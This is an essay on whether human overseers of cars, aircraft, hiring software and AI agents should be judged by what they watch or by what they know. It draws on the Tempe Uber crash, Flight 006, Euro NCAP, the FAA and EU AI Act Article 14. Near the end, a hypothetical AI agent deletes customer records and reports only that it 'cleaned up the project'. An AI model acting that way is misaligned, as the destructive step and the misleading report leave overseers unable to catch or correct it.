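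The captain checked the right instrument, cross-checked it against two others, and still did not know which way up he was. The pilot with the stuck gauge had the same problem, but the captain's instruments were working. Telling him to monitor more carefully would not have helped at this point, though practice in recognising and recovering from unusual attitudes might have. China Airlines' simulator course did not include such practice, and the board found that the major US airlines' courses for wide-bodied jets were similar.

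The board nevertheless made no new recommendations, but it repeated an earlier call for training in crew coordination, which fits its finding about monitoring fairly well. The engine checklists gave the first officer nothing to do, and the captain had asked him only to request a lower altitude. If the captain had told him to fly the aircraft, or at least to watch its attitude, the captain would have been free to attend to the engine.

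### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph, and Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

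The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Investigators could be this definite because a camera inside the car had filmed her. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

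The NTSB ruled out the operator's "knowledge of the automated driving system operation" as a factor. She had completed a training course of at least three weeks, which taught operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, and had driven that route 73 times with the system on. In this report's terms, the NTSB was satisfied with her mental model. But her situation model was incomplete, since she evidently did not know that anyone was in the road until the last second or so. Lack of knowledge therefore did play a part in the crash, even though the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

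The NTSB also blamed Uber's self-driving division for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and inadequate safeguards against complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors could review footage from the inward-facing cameras but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

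Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

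Prosecutors first charged the operator with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

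The change of charge is relevant to the difference between knowing and doing. In Arizona, negligent homicide involves failing to perceive a serious risk, while endangerment involves being aware of the risk and consciously disregarding it. Here the risk was that of looking away, and she could have been aware of it without knowing Herzberg was there. Her guilty plea was also part of a bargain, so it is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

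She had told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". This may be an honest account of what she knew, because a person in the road would seem to appear suddenly to someone who had been looking down for five seconds.

### The same events under the other definition

Both probable causes are about activity, but an investigator could restate each as a finding about knowledge without changing any of the facts.

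| Accident | Finding about activity | What it suggests | Finding about knowledge | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 006 | The captain stopped scanning the attitude display | Practise scanning, fly by hand after an engine failure, give the first officer the job of watching attitude | The captain did not know how steep the bank was or that the autopilot had almost no correction left | Warn of a steep bank, warn when the autopilot nears its limit |
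| Tempe | The operator looked down instead of at the road | Monitor the operator's gaze, review the films, put a second person in the car | The operator did not know that someone was crossing or that the car would not stop | Alert the operator sooner, show what the system has detected and what it intends to do |

Findings about what the operator did mostly lead to remedies for the person, while findings about what the operator knew mostly lead to remedies for the equipment. When an investigator writes that a pilot "failed to monitor", readers will naturally ask how to change the pilot's conduct. If the investigator writes instead that the pilot "did not know that the autopilot was at its limit", readers may ask why nothing in the cockpit showed this. There are exceptions, since a camera that watches the operator is an equipment remedy for a problem of conduct, and an instructor can improve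 a pilot's knowledge.

Giving the operator in Tempe the missing knowledge would not have been simple. When the software first detected Herzberg, it classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path, and a system that alerted the operator to every such object would sound constantly. Uber's software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. In the simulation, Volvo's own collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. That might have been enough for an operator who was looking down, but it would have been close. Many of Volvo's test-track drivers crashed even though they had about three seconds to act and were already looking at the road.

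After the crash, Uber adopted remedies of both kinds. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also taught operators more about what the system could and couldn't do. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on as well, which protects a pedestrian even when the operator isn't looking and doesn't know the pedestrian is there. That may have been the most useful change for a crash like this one, though neither definition of awareness leads to it directly.

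### Explaining the crash by the crash

Some researchers think investigators shouldn't use situation awareness as an explanation at all. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), the psychologist John Flach warned that treating awareness as an object inside the operator's head risks circular reasoning, in which awareness "is presented as the cause of itself".

An investigator who attributes a crash to lost situation awareness can be reasoning in a circle. The investigator reasons that a crew who understood their situation would not have flown the aircraft that way, so they must have lost situation awareness, and then gives that loss as the reason for the crash. Because the crash was the only evidence of the loss, the explanation adds only a technical name.

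The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Roel van Winsen have criticized accident reports for citing a loss of awareness. Dekker argues that saying a crew lost awareness mostly means that investigators now know something the crew didn't know then. After an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, investigators wrote of a loss of awareness. The crew presumably didn't mean to use the wrong runway, so we already knew they were mistaken about where they were. We would still like to know why the wrong runway looked right to them.

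Charles Billings said more bluntly in his talk for Garland and Endsley's conference that constructs, the concepts researchers use to organise what they observe, can't cause anything. That is true of "situation awareness" as a general term, but a particular belief can cause something. If the captain of Flight 006 thought the wings were nearly level, that belief helps explain why he disconnected the autopilot without first correcting the roll. An investigator who names the belief makes a claim that evidence could disprove, such as a recording of the captain remarking on the steep bank. The claim that he "lost situation awareness" is much harder to disprove, because investigators can always find some fact he didn't know.

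### The awareness a pilot should have had

Adams and Pew distinguish between what a pilot ought to have known and what the pilot did know. This distinction matters most after an accident, when it is easy to list the facts that would have saved the aircraft and say the pilot "lost" them, even though the pilot may never have known them or had any way of learning them.

After Flight 006, engineers took apart the failed engine's fuel control and found about four thousandths of an inch of wear, which helped to explain why the engine had not sped up with the others. The wear is an extreme example of an important fact that nobody could expect a pilot at 41,000 feet to know. The plane's bank was different because three displays were showing it. The autopilot's state falls between these two cases. The captain could have worked it out from the angle of the control wheel, but the wheel was not part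 of his regular scan.

Adams and Pew also point out that relevant information isn't always labelled as relevant. Pilots have to recognise its significance from what they already know, and it often arrives just when their current task is most demanding. An investigator who knows that the flaps were up at Detroit, or that Flight 006 was about to roll, can pick out the signals that mattered, but the crews had to pick them out from everything else without that knowledge.

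In the Tempe crash, Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and nothing blocked the operator's view of her. But the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point, because the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually scan beyond their own lane. The investigators were more confident about the moment the car entered the straight, 3.9 seconds before the impact. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. They were comparing the operator with an attentive person, which is fairer than comparing her with the car's sensors.

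### Whether "failed to monitor" escapes the circle

Endsley answers the charge of circularity by arguing that researchers measure awareness separately from performance. Someone who takes a SAGAT test gets a score before anyone knows how the flight will end. She also argues that investigators who find a gap in awareness should then look for its causes in design, training and workload. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made a similar defence in 2008 against earlier criticism by Dekker and his colleagues. They argued that awareness is distinct from decisions and performance, and that researchers can check its accuracy against the true state of the world.

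For experiments, these replies succeed in showing that awareness is distinct from a good result, so the concept is not inherently circular. They help much less with accidents, where investigators have no record of what people believed to compare with the actual situation. The flight recorder captured the true bank of Flight 006 second by second, but no instrument recorded what the captain believed it to be. If investigators infer his belief from the fact that he lost control, their reasoning is circular again.

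A finding about activity looks safer because activity can leave a record. In Tempe, video showed that about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break and without incident. An investigator who saw only that part of the video would still say that she was failing to monitor the road, because watching it was her job and the company prohibited phones. That judgement isn't circular, because the video and the rule it rests on both existed before the crash.

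Besides showing that the operator looked away, the NTSB tested the car's brakes and studied the sight lines to find out whether watching the road would have made a difference. Without that step, "failed to monitor" would have been true but might not have explained the crash. If Herzberg had stepped out from behind a wall half a second before the impact, for example, watching the road would not have helped.

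The finding on Flight 006 is less secure. No recording showed where the captain was looking. The board relied partly on his own account of concentrating on the airspeed, which is evidence independent of the outcome, and partly on his failure to respond as the aircraft rolled past 45 degrees, which is part of the outcome the finding is meant to explain. He might have glanced at the attitude display and misread or disbelieved it, as he did moments later. The word "properly" in the probable cause also needs a standard, but the board did not say how often a captain with a failed engine should look at his attitude display. Without that standard, it is easy to assume in hindsight that he should have looked often enough to prevent the accident.

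A finding that an operator "failed to monitor" can be as circular as a finding that the operator "lost situation awareness". It is not circular when investigators have a record of what the operator did, a standard that was in force beforehand, and some reason to think that meeting the standard would have changed the result. A finding about knowledge can meet the same conditions. If a pilot says on the voice recorder that the wings are level while the flight recorder shows a steep bank, investigators have good evidence of a false belief without reasoning backwards from the crash. In practice, findings about activity are easier to support, because cameras record where people look far more often than people say what they believe.

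Even a sound finding about what the operator was doing doesn't explain why she stopped watching, and the explanation can again be circular. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cites one definition of complacency as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state, which is roughly a belief, and another as insufficient attention to an automated system. The second definition can't explain why she paid insufficient attention, because it only restates that she did. A belief could explain it, but the investigators had no direct evidence of what she believed.

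Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked in a separate statement why anyone would look at a phone so often in such a job, and answered that she had made the same trip 73 times successfully. Her record is a different kind of evidence for complacency, and research has found that people detect failures less well in systems that rarely fail. But she might have been bored, or might have behaved the same way on her first trip alone. Video of her earlier shifts, if it survived, could have helped to settle this by showing whether she looked down more often as the uneventful trips added up, which would support complacency as the explanation, or had done so from the start, which would count against it.

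### What investigators cannot recover

People's memories are an unreliable guide to what they knew. The captain of Flight 006 said the aircraft had twice exceeded its maximum speed, but the reliable recorder data showed that it had not. The flight engineer misremembered when he had switched on the engines' standby ignition. In Tempe, the operator said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but the tablet's log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The log can't show whether she was confused or protecting herself.

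Recordings have gaps too. The camera in the Tempe car filmed the operator's face but not her phone. The NTSB concluded that she was watching the phone, since she had put it in the lower part of the console and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove that she was looking at the screen. This uncertainty makes little difference to the finding that she failed to monitor the road, since her eyes were off the road in any case, but it matters more in deciding how much to blame her.

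The view from the windscreen is also hard to recreate. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that a person could see much further than the film from the car's forward camera suggested. Herzberg becomes visible in the film only about two seconds before the impact, so anyone judging by it would think that the operator had little chance. A police officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, which makes a person far easier to see.

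A more general difficulty is that investigators study the trips that end badly. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, and it usually checked the films only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Nobody knows how many others spent a third of their time looking down and finished their shifts without incident. If many did, looking down was still dangerous, but this operator differed from those colleagues largely because Herzberg was crossing the road during one of the operator's glances down. To find out how much looking away raises the risk, someone would have to score films of ordinary trips the same way as the film of the crash, preferably without knowing which was which.

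## How overseers are judged in cars, cockpits and AI systems

Investigators judge an overseer after something has gone wrong, and usually only on that trip. Regulators, examiners and employers have to judge overseers beforehand or on the job. They need a written standard, so they have to decide whether a good overseer is someone who keeps watching or someone who knows what is going on. Most standards in use in late 2026 mention both, but day-to-day checks nearly always test only whether the overseer is watching.

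### What a car can detect about its driver

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other countries follow vehicle rules that governments negotiate at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers systems that steer and control speed for long stretches while a driver supervises. UNECE (2024) says in the introduction that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and "shall permanently monitor" their surroundings and the system's performance.

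This duty concerns what the driver does, so a driver could watch the road all day, be quite wrong about what the car will do next, and still meet the duty's literal terms.

Cars monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Many use a torque sensor to detect the small turning forces that hands apply to the steering wheel. It can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without pushing, and a driver can fool it by hanging a weight from one side. A capacitive sensor in the rim detects touch instead. An infrared camera facing the driver tracks which way the head is pointing and, if the pupils are visible, where the driver is looking. Regulation 171 allows the system to use head direction when it temporarily can't detect the eyes.

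Euro NCAP is a consumer body that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. It can't ban a car, but manufacturers want to score well. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines the driver states that a monitoring system should recognise.

| State | What the system has to pick up |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
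| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or closed for 6 seconds or more |

In the protocol, drivers who turn their heads to look away are called "owls", and those who mainly move their eyes are called "lizards". A system that tracks only head movement will miss the second group and lose points.

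Even a system that meets these definitions may warn too late. It would have warned the operator in Tempe only two or three seconds before the impact. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) also lets a manufacturer delay some warnings while the car is steering itself, for instance from 3 seconds to 4.5, as long as the delay depends on road conditions. This is surprising, since drivers who are only supervising have less to bring their eyes back to the road. Euro NCAP probably allows the delay because frequent warnings annoy people. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a car can lose its points for a feature that causes serious problems with driver acceptance.

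Euro NCAP does consider what the driver knows. It describes short distractions as glances that cumulatively reduce "the driver's awareness of the driving situation", and the distraction ends only when the driver has looked at the road long enough to assess it fully. But the camera measures only how long the driver looked, which is weakly linked to what the driver knows. Many of the 28% who crashed on Volvo's test track watched the obstacle approach and waited for the car to steer. A driver doing this would look fully engaged on camera.

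Cars earn points for knowledge based on what the manufacturer tells the driver. A system's name earns 10 points if it includes a word like "assist", 5 if it is neutral, and none if it suggests automation, as "auto" and "pilot" do. A clear handbook earns 5 points, and displays that show how much the car is doing can earn up to 25. Drivers can't understand a system if they can't see what it is doing, so this information matters. But a car can earn full marks even if its owner has never opened the handbook, so the points don't measure whether drivers understand the system.

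Euro NCAP combines the scores in a way that discourages manufacturers from adding assistance without also keeping the driver involved. If V is the score for assistance and E the score for driver engagement, each out of 100, then

assistance competence = the smaller of V and E

Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 85 for its safety backup, such as emergency braking. Its total is 60 + 85 = 145, which earns the grade "good". Raising engagement to 90 would increase the total to 175 and earn "very good", while improving the steering would add nothing. The engagement score covers monitoring, displays, consumer information and how easily the driver can steer against the system, but none of it is based on questioning drivers.

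These rules are putting less weight on detecting drivers' hands. Euro NCAP gives only 5 of its 25 monitoring points for it, and none of those 5 to a system that relies on torque alone. The *UN R171* (2026) entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes an April 2026 proposal to let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The site also reports that a UN working party has approved further draft amendments to the regulation. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring in them but worried that more hands-off driving could bring assistance too close to full automation.

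GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that governments voted 35 to 0 to adopt a separate UN regulation on systems that warn distracted drivers. This regulation also defines distraction by where the driver is looking.

Tracking a driver's eyes is probably a better guide than tracking their hands to whether they have a chance of noticing a hazard, but both methods record only what the driver does.

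### What reminders change on the road

Data from ordinary driving suggest that people quickly learn what a monitoring system will accept. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used its Autopilot system before. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it switched on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, which was normally enough to stop the warning from escalating.

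Escalated warnings became rarer over the month, but video showed that drivers also became more likely to be looking away, doing something else or keeping both hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. They had learned how long they could wait and how little they had to do when the reminder came. Judged by the car's log alone, they would have seemed to have become better supervisors.

The study had only fourteen participants and no comparison group with the reminders turned off, which might have behaved even worse. The cars also monitored drivers through steering torque, which is easier to satisfy than camera monitoring. A driver who has to look at the road to silence a warning may see something useful there. The study is good evidence that compliance with a reminder can improve while attention declines, but it can't show how often this happens with newer systems.

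These records also did not include what the drivers expected the car to do. A driver who nudges the wheel at every warning may know the system's limits well and want to stop an unnecessary alarm, or may believe the car drives itself and consider the warning a nuisance.

Some designs penalize drivers for repeated inattention. Euro NCAP offers up to four bonus points for a system that locks the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. This gives drivers a reason to avoid the first warning as well as to respond to it. The lockout also returns the driving to someone who has just been distracted, so Euro NCAP requires the car to hand over in a controllable way.

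### A pilot whom the examiner could question at any time

US flight tests came closer to testing what an overseer knows than any car has. Under a heading for situational awareness, the FAA's *Private Pilot Practical Test Standards for Airplane* (2011) required applicants to "state the current situation at any time during the flight" in a way that showed they had accurately assessed the flight's present and future status. The assessment had to include the weather, terrain, traffic, fuel and the aircraft itself.

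A second item covered the autopilot and the flight management computer. At any time, the applicant should be able to name the current mode and the next one. A pilot might press the right buttons by habit and still fail this, or pass after just hearing the mode from somebody else.

An applicant who didn't know the fuel state could look at the gauge before answering, as in SPAM. The FAA set no time limit for the answer, so the examiner had to decide whether a long search counted as awareness. The examiner also had no simulator record and could check answers only against what was visible from the next seat. If a gauge had stuck, the applicant and examiner might have agreed on the wrong answer.

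The same test also covered what applicants did. Under the situational awareness heading, they had to use the displays to maintain an accurate picture. Elsewhere, the FAA listed failure to scan properly for other aircraft before and during manoeuvres as a typical reason to fail someone, so an applicant could answer every question correctly and still fail. Examiners also had to create realistic distractions and see whether the applicant kept flying safely.

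The knowledge test was less strict than it sounds. The FAA introduced its list of things to state and explain with the word "should", which the document's introduction uses for desirable rather than mandatory actions. But the FAA also told examiners that competence in managing a flight as the only pilot, including situational awareness, must be evident in every task. An examiner would have had good grounds for failing an applicant who couldn't say where the aircraft was going, but perhaps not for failing one who made a single mistake about the autopilot's next mode.

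The FAA has since replaced this document. The FAA's list of current test standards, *Airman Certification Standards* (2024), gives 31 May 2024 as the effective date of those for private, commercial, instrument and airline pilots of aeroplanes. In August 2026, the FAA's *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (2026) mentioned revisions only to the standards for sport pilots.

The new standards divide each task into what the applicant must know, consider and do. In the private pilot standard, loss of situational awareness now appears mainly as a risk that applicants must identify, assess and mitigate within particular tasks, alongside distraction and poor prioritization. The FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024) treats automation similarly. Under aircraft systems, the risks an applicant must manage include detecting failures and the "monitoring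 and management of automated systems". It also requires the applicant to explain how the aircraft's systems work.

Explaining a system tests the pilot's mental model, but managing a risk is harder to classify. Suppose an examiner asks how an applicant guards against losing track of the autopilot, and the applicant replies, "I read every mode change aloud from the display." The habit is sensible, and the examiner can watch for it in the air. But the answer describes an activity, and the applicant might read out a mode without knowing what the aircraft will do in it, as some of the experienced Boeing 747 pilots in Sarter's experiment may have done. The old question about the next mode would have been more likely to reveal this.

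Examiners are still free to ask that question, and many presumably do. In June 2026, an examiner writing for AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described sitting as a passenger to observe how "a crew of one" conducts an instrument flight. Applicants must fly one approach without the autopilot but are encouraged to use it for the rest of the test, so the examiner can see how they supervise it as well as how they fly. Examiners seem to vary in how much they rely on watching and how much on asking.

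Pilots take the test, whatever its form, on a day when they have prepared and expect questions. A pass, which the captain of Flight 006 would very likely have earned, is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will perform three hours into a quiet night flight some years later.

The FAA's guidance hasn't always distinguished the two meanings either. In 2014, the FAA told air traffic control supervisors that situational awareness is a "continuous extraction of environmental information", almost word for word the start of Dominguez's definition. In the next sentence, it said that, simply put, the term means knowing what is going on around you. A supervisor could cite the first sentence to criticise a controller for not scanning the screen, or the second to excuse the controller if they still knew what was going on.

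### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, phrase by phrase

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Article 14 sets out what the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do. The table sorts the article's main phrases and applies each to a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

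| Phrase | What it concerns | For the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Understanding | Knows that the software handles foreign qualifications badly |
| "duly monitor its operation" | Monitoring | Checks the rankings regularly |
| "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" | Monitoring, then intervention | Notices that nobody over 50 has made the shortlist, and reports it |
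| "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output | Understanding of oneself | Knows how tempting it is to accept the top five names |
| "correctly interpret" the output | Understanding | Knows that a score of 80 is a rank, not an 80% chance of success |
| "disregard, override or reverse the output", or not use the system at all | Ability to intervene | Can interview someone whom the software ranked last |
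| "intervene in the operation" or interrupt it with a "stop" button | Ability to intervene | Can halt the screening of all applicants |

Understanding appears more often here than in the rules for cars, and it takes two forms. Knowledge of the system's limitations is a mental model, which the recruiter can acquire on a training course. Interpreting a particular score correctly is part of a situation model, and the recruiter has to do this again for each applicant. A certificate from the course gives the employer evidence of the recruiter's mental model, but not that the recruiter interpreted any particular score correctly.

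Detecting anomalies depends on both watching and understanding. A recruiter who reads every ranking but doesn't know what a normal one looks like can't recognise an abnormal one. Some anomalies can't be seen in any single case. The recruiter may find a good reason for rejecting each applicant over 50 and see the pattern only when someone counts the rejections, so the system has to provide totals as well as individual scores.

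"Enabled" may be the most important word in the article. Suppliers must deliver high-risk systems so that overseers are enabled to do these things, as appropriate and proportionate, but they don't have to prove that any particular overseer did understand. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum level of understanding or specifies how often someone must look to monitor "duly", which is vague in the same way as "properly" in the finding on Flight 006.

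On the other hand, the word "enabled" protects overseers. If the software marks down career breaks and the recruiter isn't told, the recruiter can't correct for it, and the first question under Article 14 is whether the supplier made that limitation understandable. A gap in an overseer's knowledge is therefore treated as a possible fault in the equipment, and accident findings about what an operator knew tend to treat such gaps the same way.

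When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This requirement is easier to check because an inspector can count two signatures. But two people who both trust the system may agree with it for the same bad reason, so the second signature adds less than it seems to unless the second person looks at the evidence before learning the first one's view.

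No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they postponed it to 2 August 2028. There are therefore no enforcement cases to show whether regulators will question overseers, inspect logs or accept training records as sufficient.

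### When a human review counts as meaningful

European privacy law has restricted fully automated decisions about people for years, and an organisation might try to escape the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office addresses this in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it last updated substantially in 2023. Under the guidance, reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation, not just make a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against the system, and they should weigh up and interpret its recommendation while considering other relevant factors.

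Checking is an activity, competence is lasting knowledge, and interpreting a recommendation requires some grasp of the case. The other requirements have little effect without authority, which is neither awareness nor assessment. A reviewer may see that the software has refused a loan by mistake and still approve the refusal because she would have to explain overruling it to a manager.

The office warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove negligence, because a perfect reviewer would agree 98% of the time with a system that is right 98% of the time.

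In its material for auditors, the office suggests a better test, similar to mystery shopping. Someone feeds the process deliberately misleading data and checks whether the reviewer disagrees with the system, as an attentive reviewer should. The auditor knows the right answer in advance, as a researcher using SAGAT does, but nobody has to stop work or answer questions. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images.

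### What the logs of AI agents record

Supervising an AI agent is more like supervising an autopilot than reviewing loans, because the agent takes many steps towards a goal and a person can stop it partway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks permission before many actions, such as changing a file, but users can let it proceed without asking.

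In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after each instruction), compared with about 5% for newer users.

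McCain and colleagues interpret this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people stop paying attention once they trust the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, in about a third of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which would be hard for someone who had lost track of the work.

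The averages could combine two very different groups. Some experienced users may follow the agent closely and interrupt often, while others start it and leave it unattended. People who complete 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the outset, for instance by being better programmers. And a log of interruptions includes only the problems somebody noticed, so when nobody stops a mistake, the record looks the same as if the agent had made none.

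Approvals are even less informative. In a March 2026 article about a feature that automatically screens an agent's actions, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic was concerned that people stop paying close attention when they approve so many, but the approval rate alone can't distinguish a good supervisor from a useless one. If an agent made 1,000 requests and 70 of them should be refused, a user who refused exactly those 70 and a user who refused 70 others would both have a 93% approval rate.

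| | Reads each request and refuses the right 70 | Refuses 70 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Bad requests stopped | 70 | About 5 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | About 65 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | About 65 |

To tell these two people apart, a company has to know which requests were bad. The approval log doesn't record that, but experts could examine a sample of the requests afterwards.

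Records of reviewed code have the same limitation. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan collected about 456,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a program, from five AI coding agents. Projects accepted the agents' proposals less often than those written by people, so the agents' proposals weren't all being approved automatically. The rejections may have come from a person who understood the code and saw a flaw, an automatic test that failed, or an owner who rejects AI contributions without reading them.

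Review time is hard to interpret when it is measured from a pull request's arrival to its approval, because it includes waiting as well as reading. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in 2025, using data from more than 10,000 developers, that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and that their review time rose by 91%. The extra time might mean that reviewers were reading unfamiliar code carefully, or that twice as many requests were waiting for the same few people, who then hurried through each one.

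Very short review times are more informative than long ones. If someone approves 400 new lines of code ten seconds after first opening them, that person has not read them. A long time is weak evidence that the reviewer read the code, because they may have been answering email.

### What each kind of rule rewards

As in the example of the 400 lines, activity records can often show that an overseer could not have known something, but they can rarely show that the overseer did know it. A driver who looked down for five seconds can't have seen what happened on the road ahead in that time, but one who was looking at the road may not have taken it in either. A rule on activity is therefore good at identifying the worst supervision but poor at telling adequate supervision from excellent.

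A rule about observable behavior is also easy to apply. A camera can check a driver many times a second for years without interrupting with questions, and it applies the same threshold to everyone. Overseers can know in advance what the rule requires, which is fair, but this also makes it easy to satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. Tesla drivers, for example, nudged the wheel to pass the car's attention check. An employee whose manager tracks review time can leave each case open for two minutes, and one whose manager worries about high approval rates can reject a few cases at random, which would make the decisions worse.

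A company that has to prove it supervised an AI system will prefer evidence that accumulates during normal work, such as logins, signatures and hours. Asking overseers what they understood might create a written record that they didn't understand much. An honest company would want to know this, but a rule that can be satisfied with signatures gives it no reason to ask.

A rule about what overseers must know directs their attention to the information they need in order to step in. To answer a question about the autopilot's next mode, a pilot has to think about what the aircraft is going to do, and nobody can prepare for that just by staring at the display. Such questions are hard to ask during real work, because a question on a motorway distracts the driver and a question about a fault reminds the overseer to look for it. Few employers can stop everything for two minutes, as a SAGAT researcher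 does. They would have to ask rarely, after the event or in a simulator, and each of these options tells them less about what overseers know during ordinary work.

Someone also has to choose which facts an overseer should have known, and that choice can be unfair. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has "cleaned up the project" but doesn't mention that it deleted a folder of customer records. An employer could correctly say that the agent's supervisor didn't know about the deletion. But if the deletion never appeared on the screen, an employer who punishes the supervisor for not knowing is punishing them for a decision the software's designers made. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

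An employer can reduce this unfairness by asking first whether the system showed the fact, then whether it did so in time and in terms an overseer could understand, and only then whether the overseer took it in. This order fits the wording of Article 14, where the supplier has to make understanding possible before the overseer can be expected to understand. Asking these questions takes more work than checking a signature, and the system has to record what was on the screen at each moment, which a log of the agent's actions may not include.

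Planted errors combine some of the advantages of both kinds of rule. They test whether a person notices what matters, they have a known answer, and an employer can repeat them without interrupting the work. A reviewer can't pass just by spending a long time on each case. The employer also has to count false alarms, as Collier and Follesø did with their control-room operators, so that reviewers can't pass by rejecting everything.

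Planting errors suits some jobs much better than others. A bank can add a false loan application to the pile and withdraw it before any harm is done, and a company can give an agent's supervisor a fake request to delete a test file. But a tester can't responsibly put an obstacle in front of a supervising driver on a public road. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of failure the tester has thought of, and people may learn to recognize them. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they keep reviewers more alert than the job normally would. This is good for safety but makes the score a poor guide to how the reviewers would do without them.
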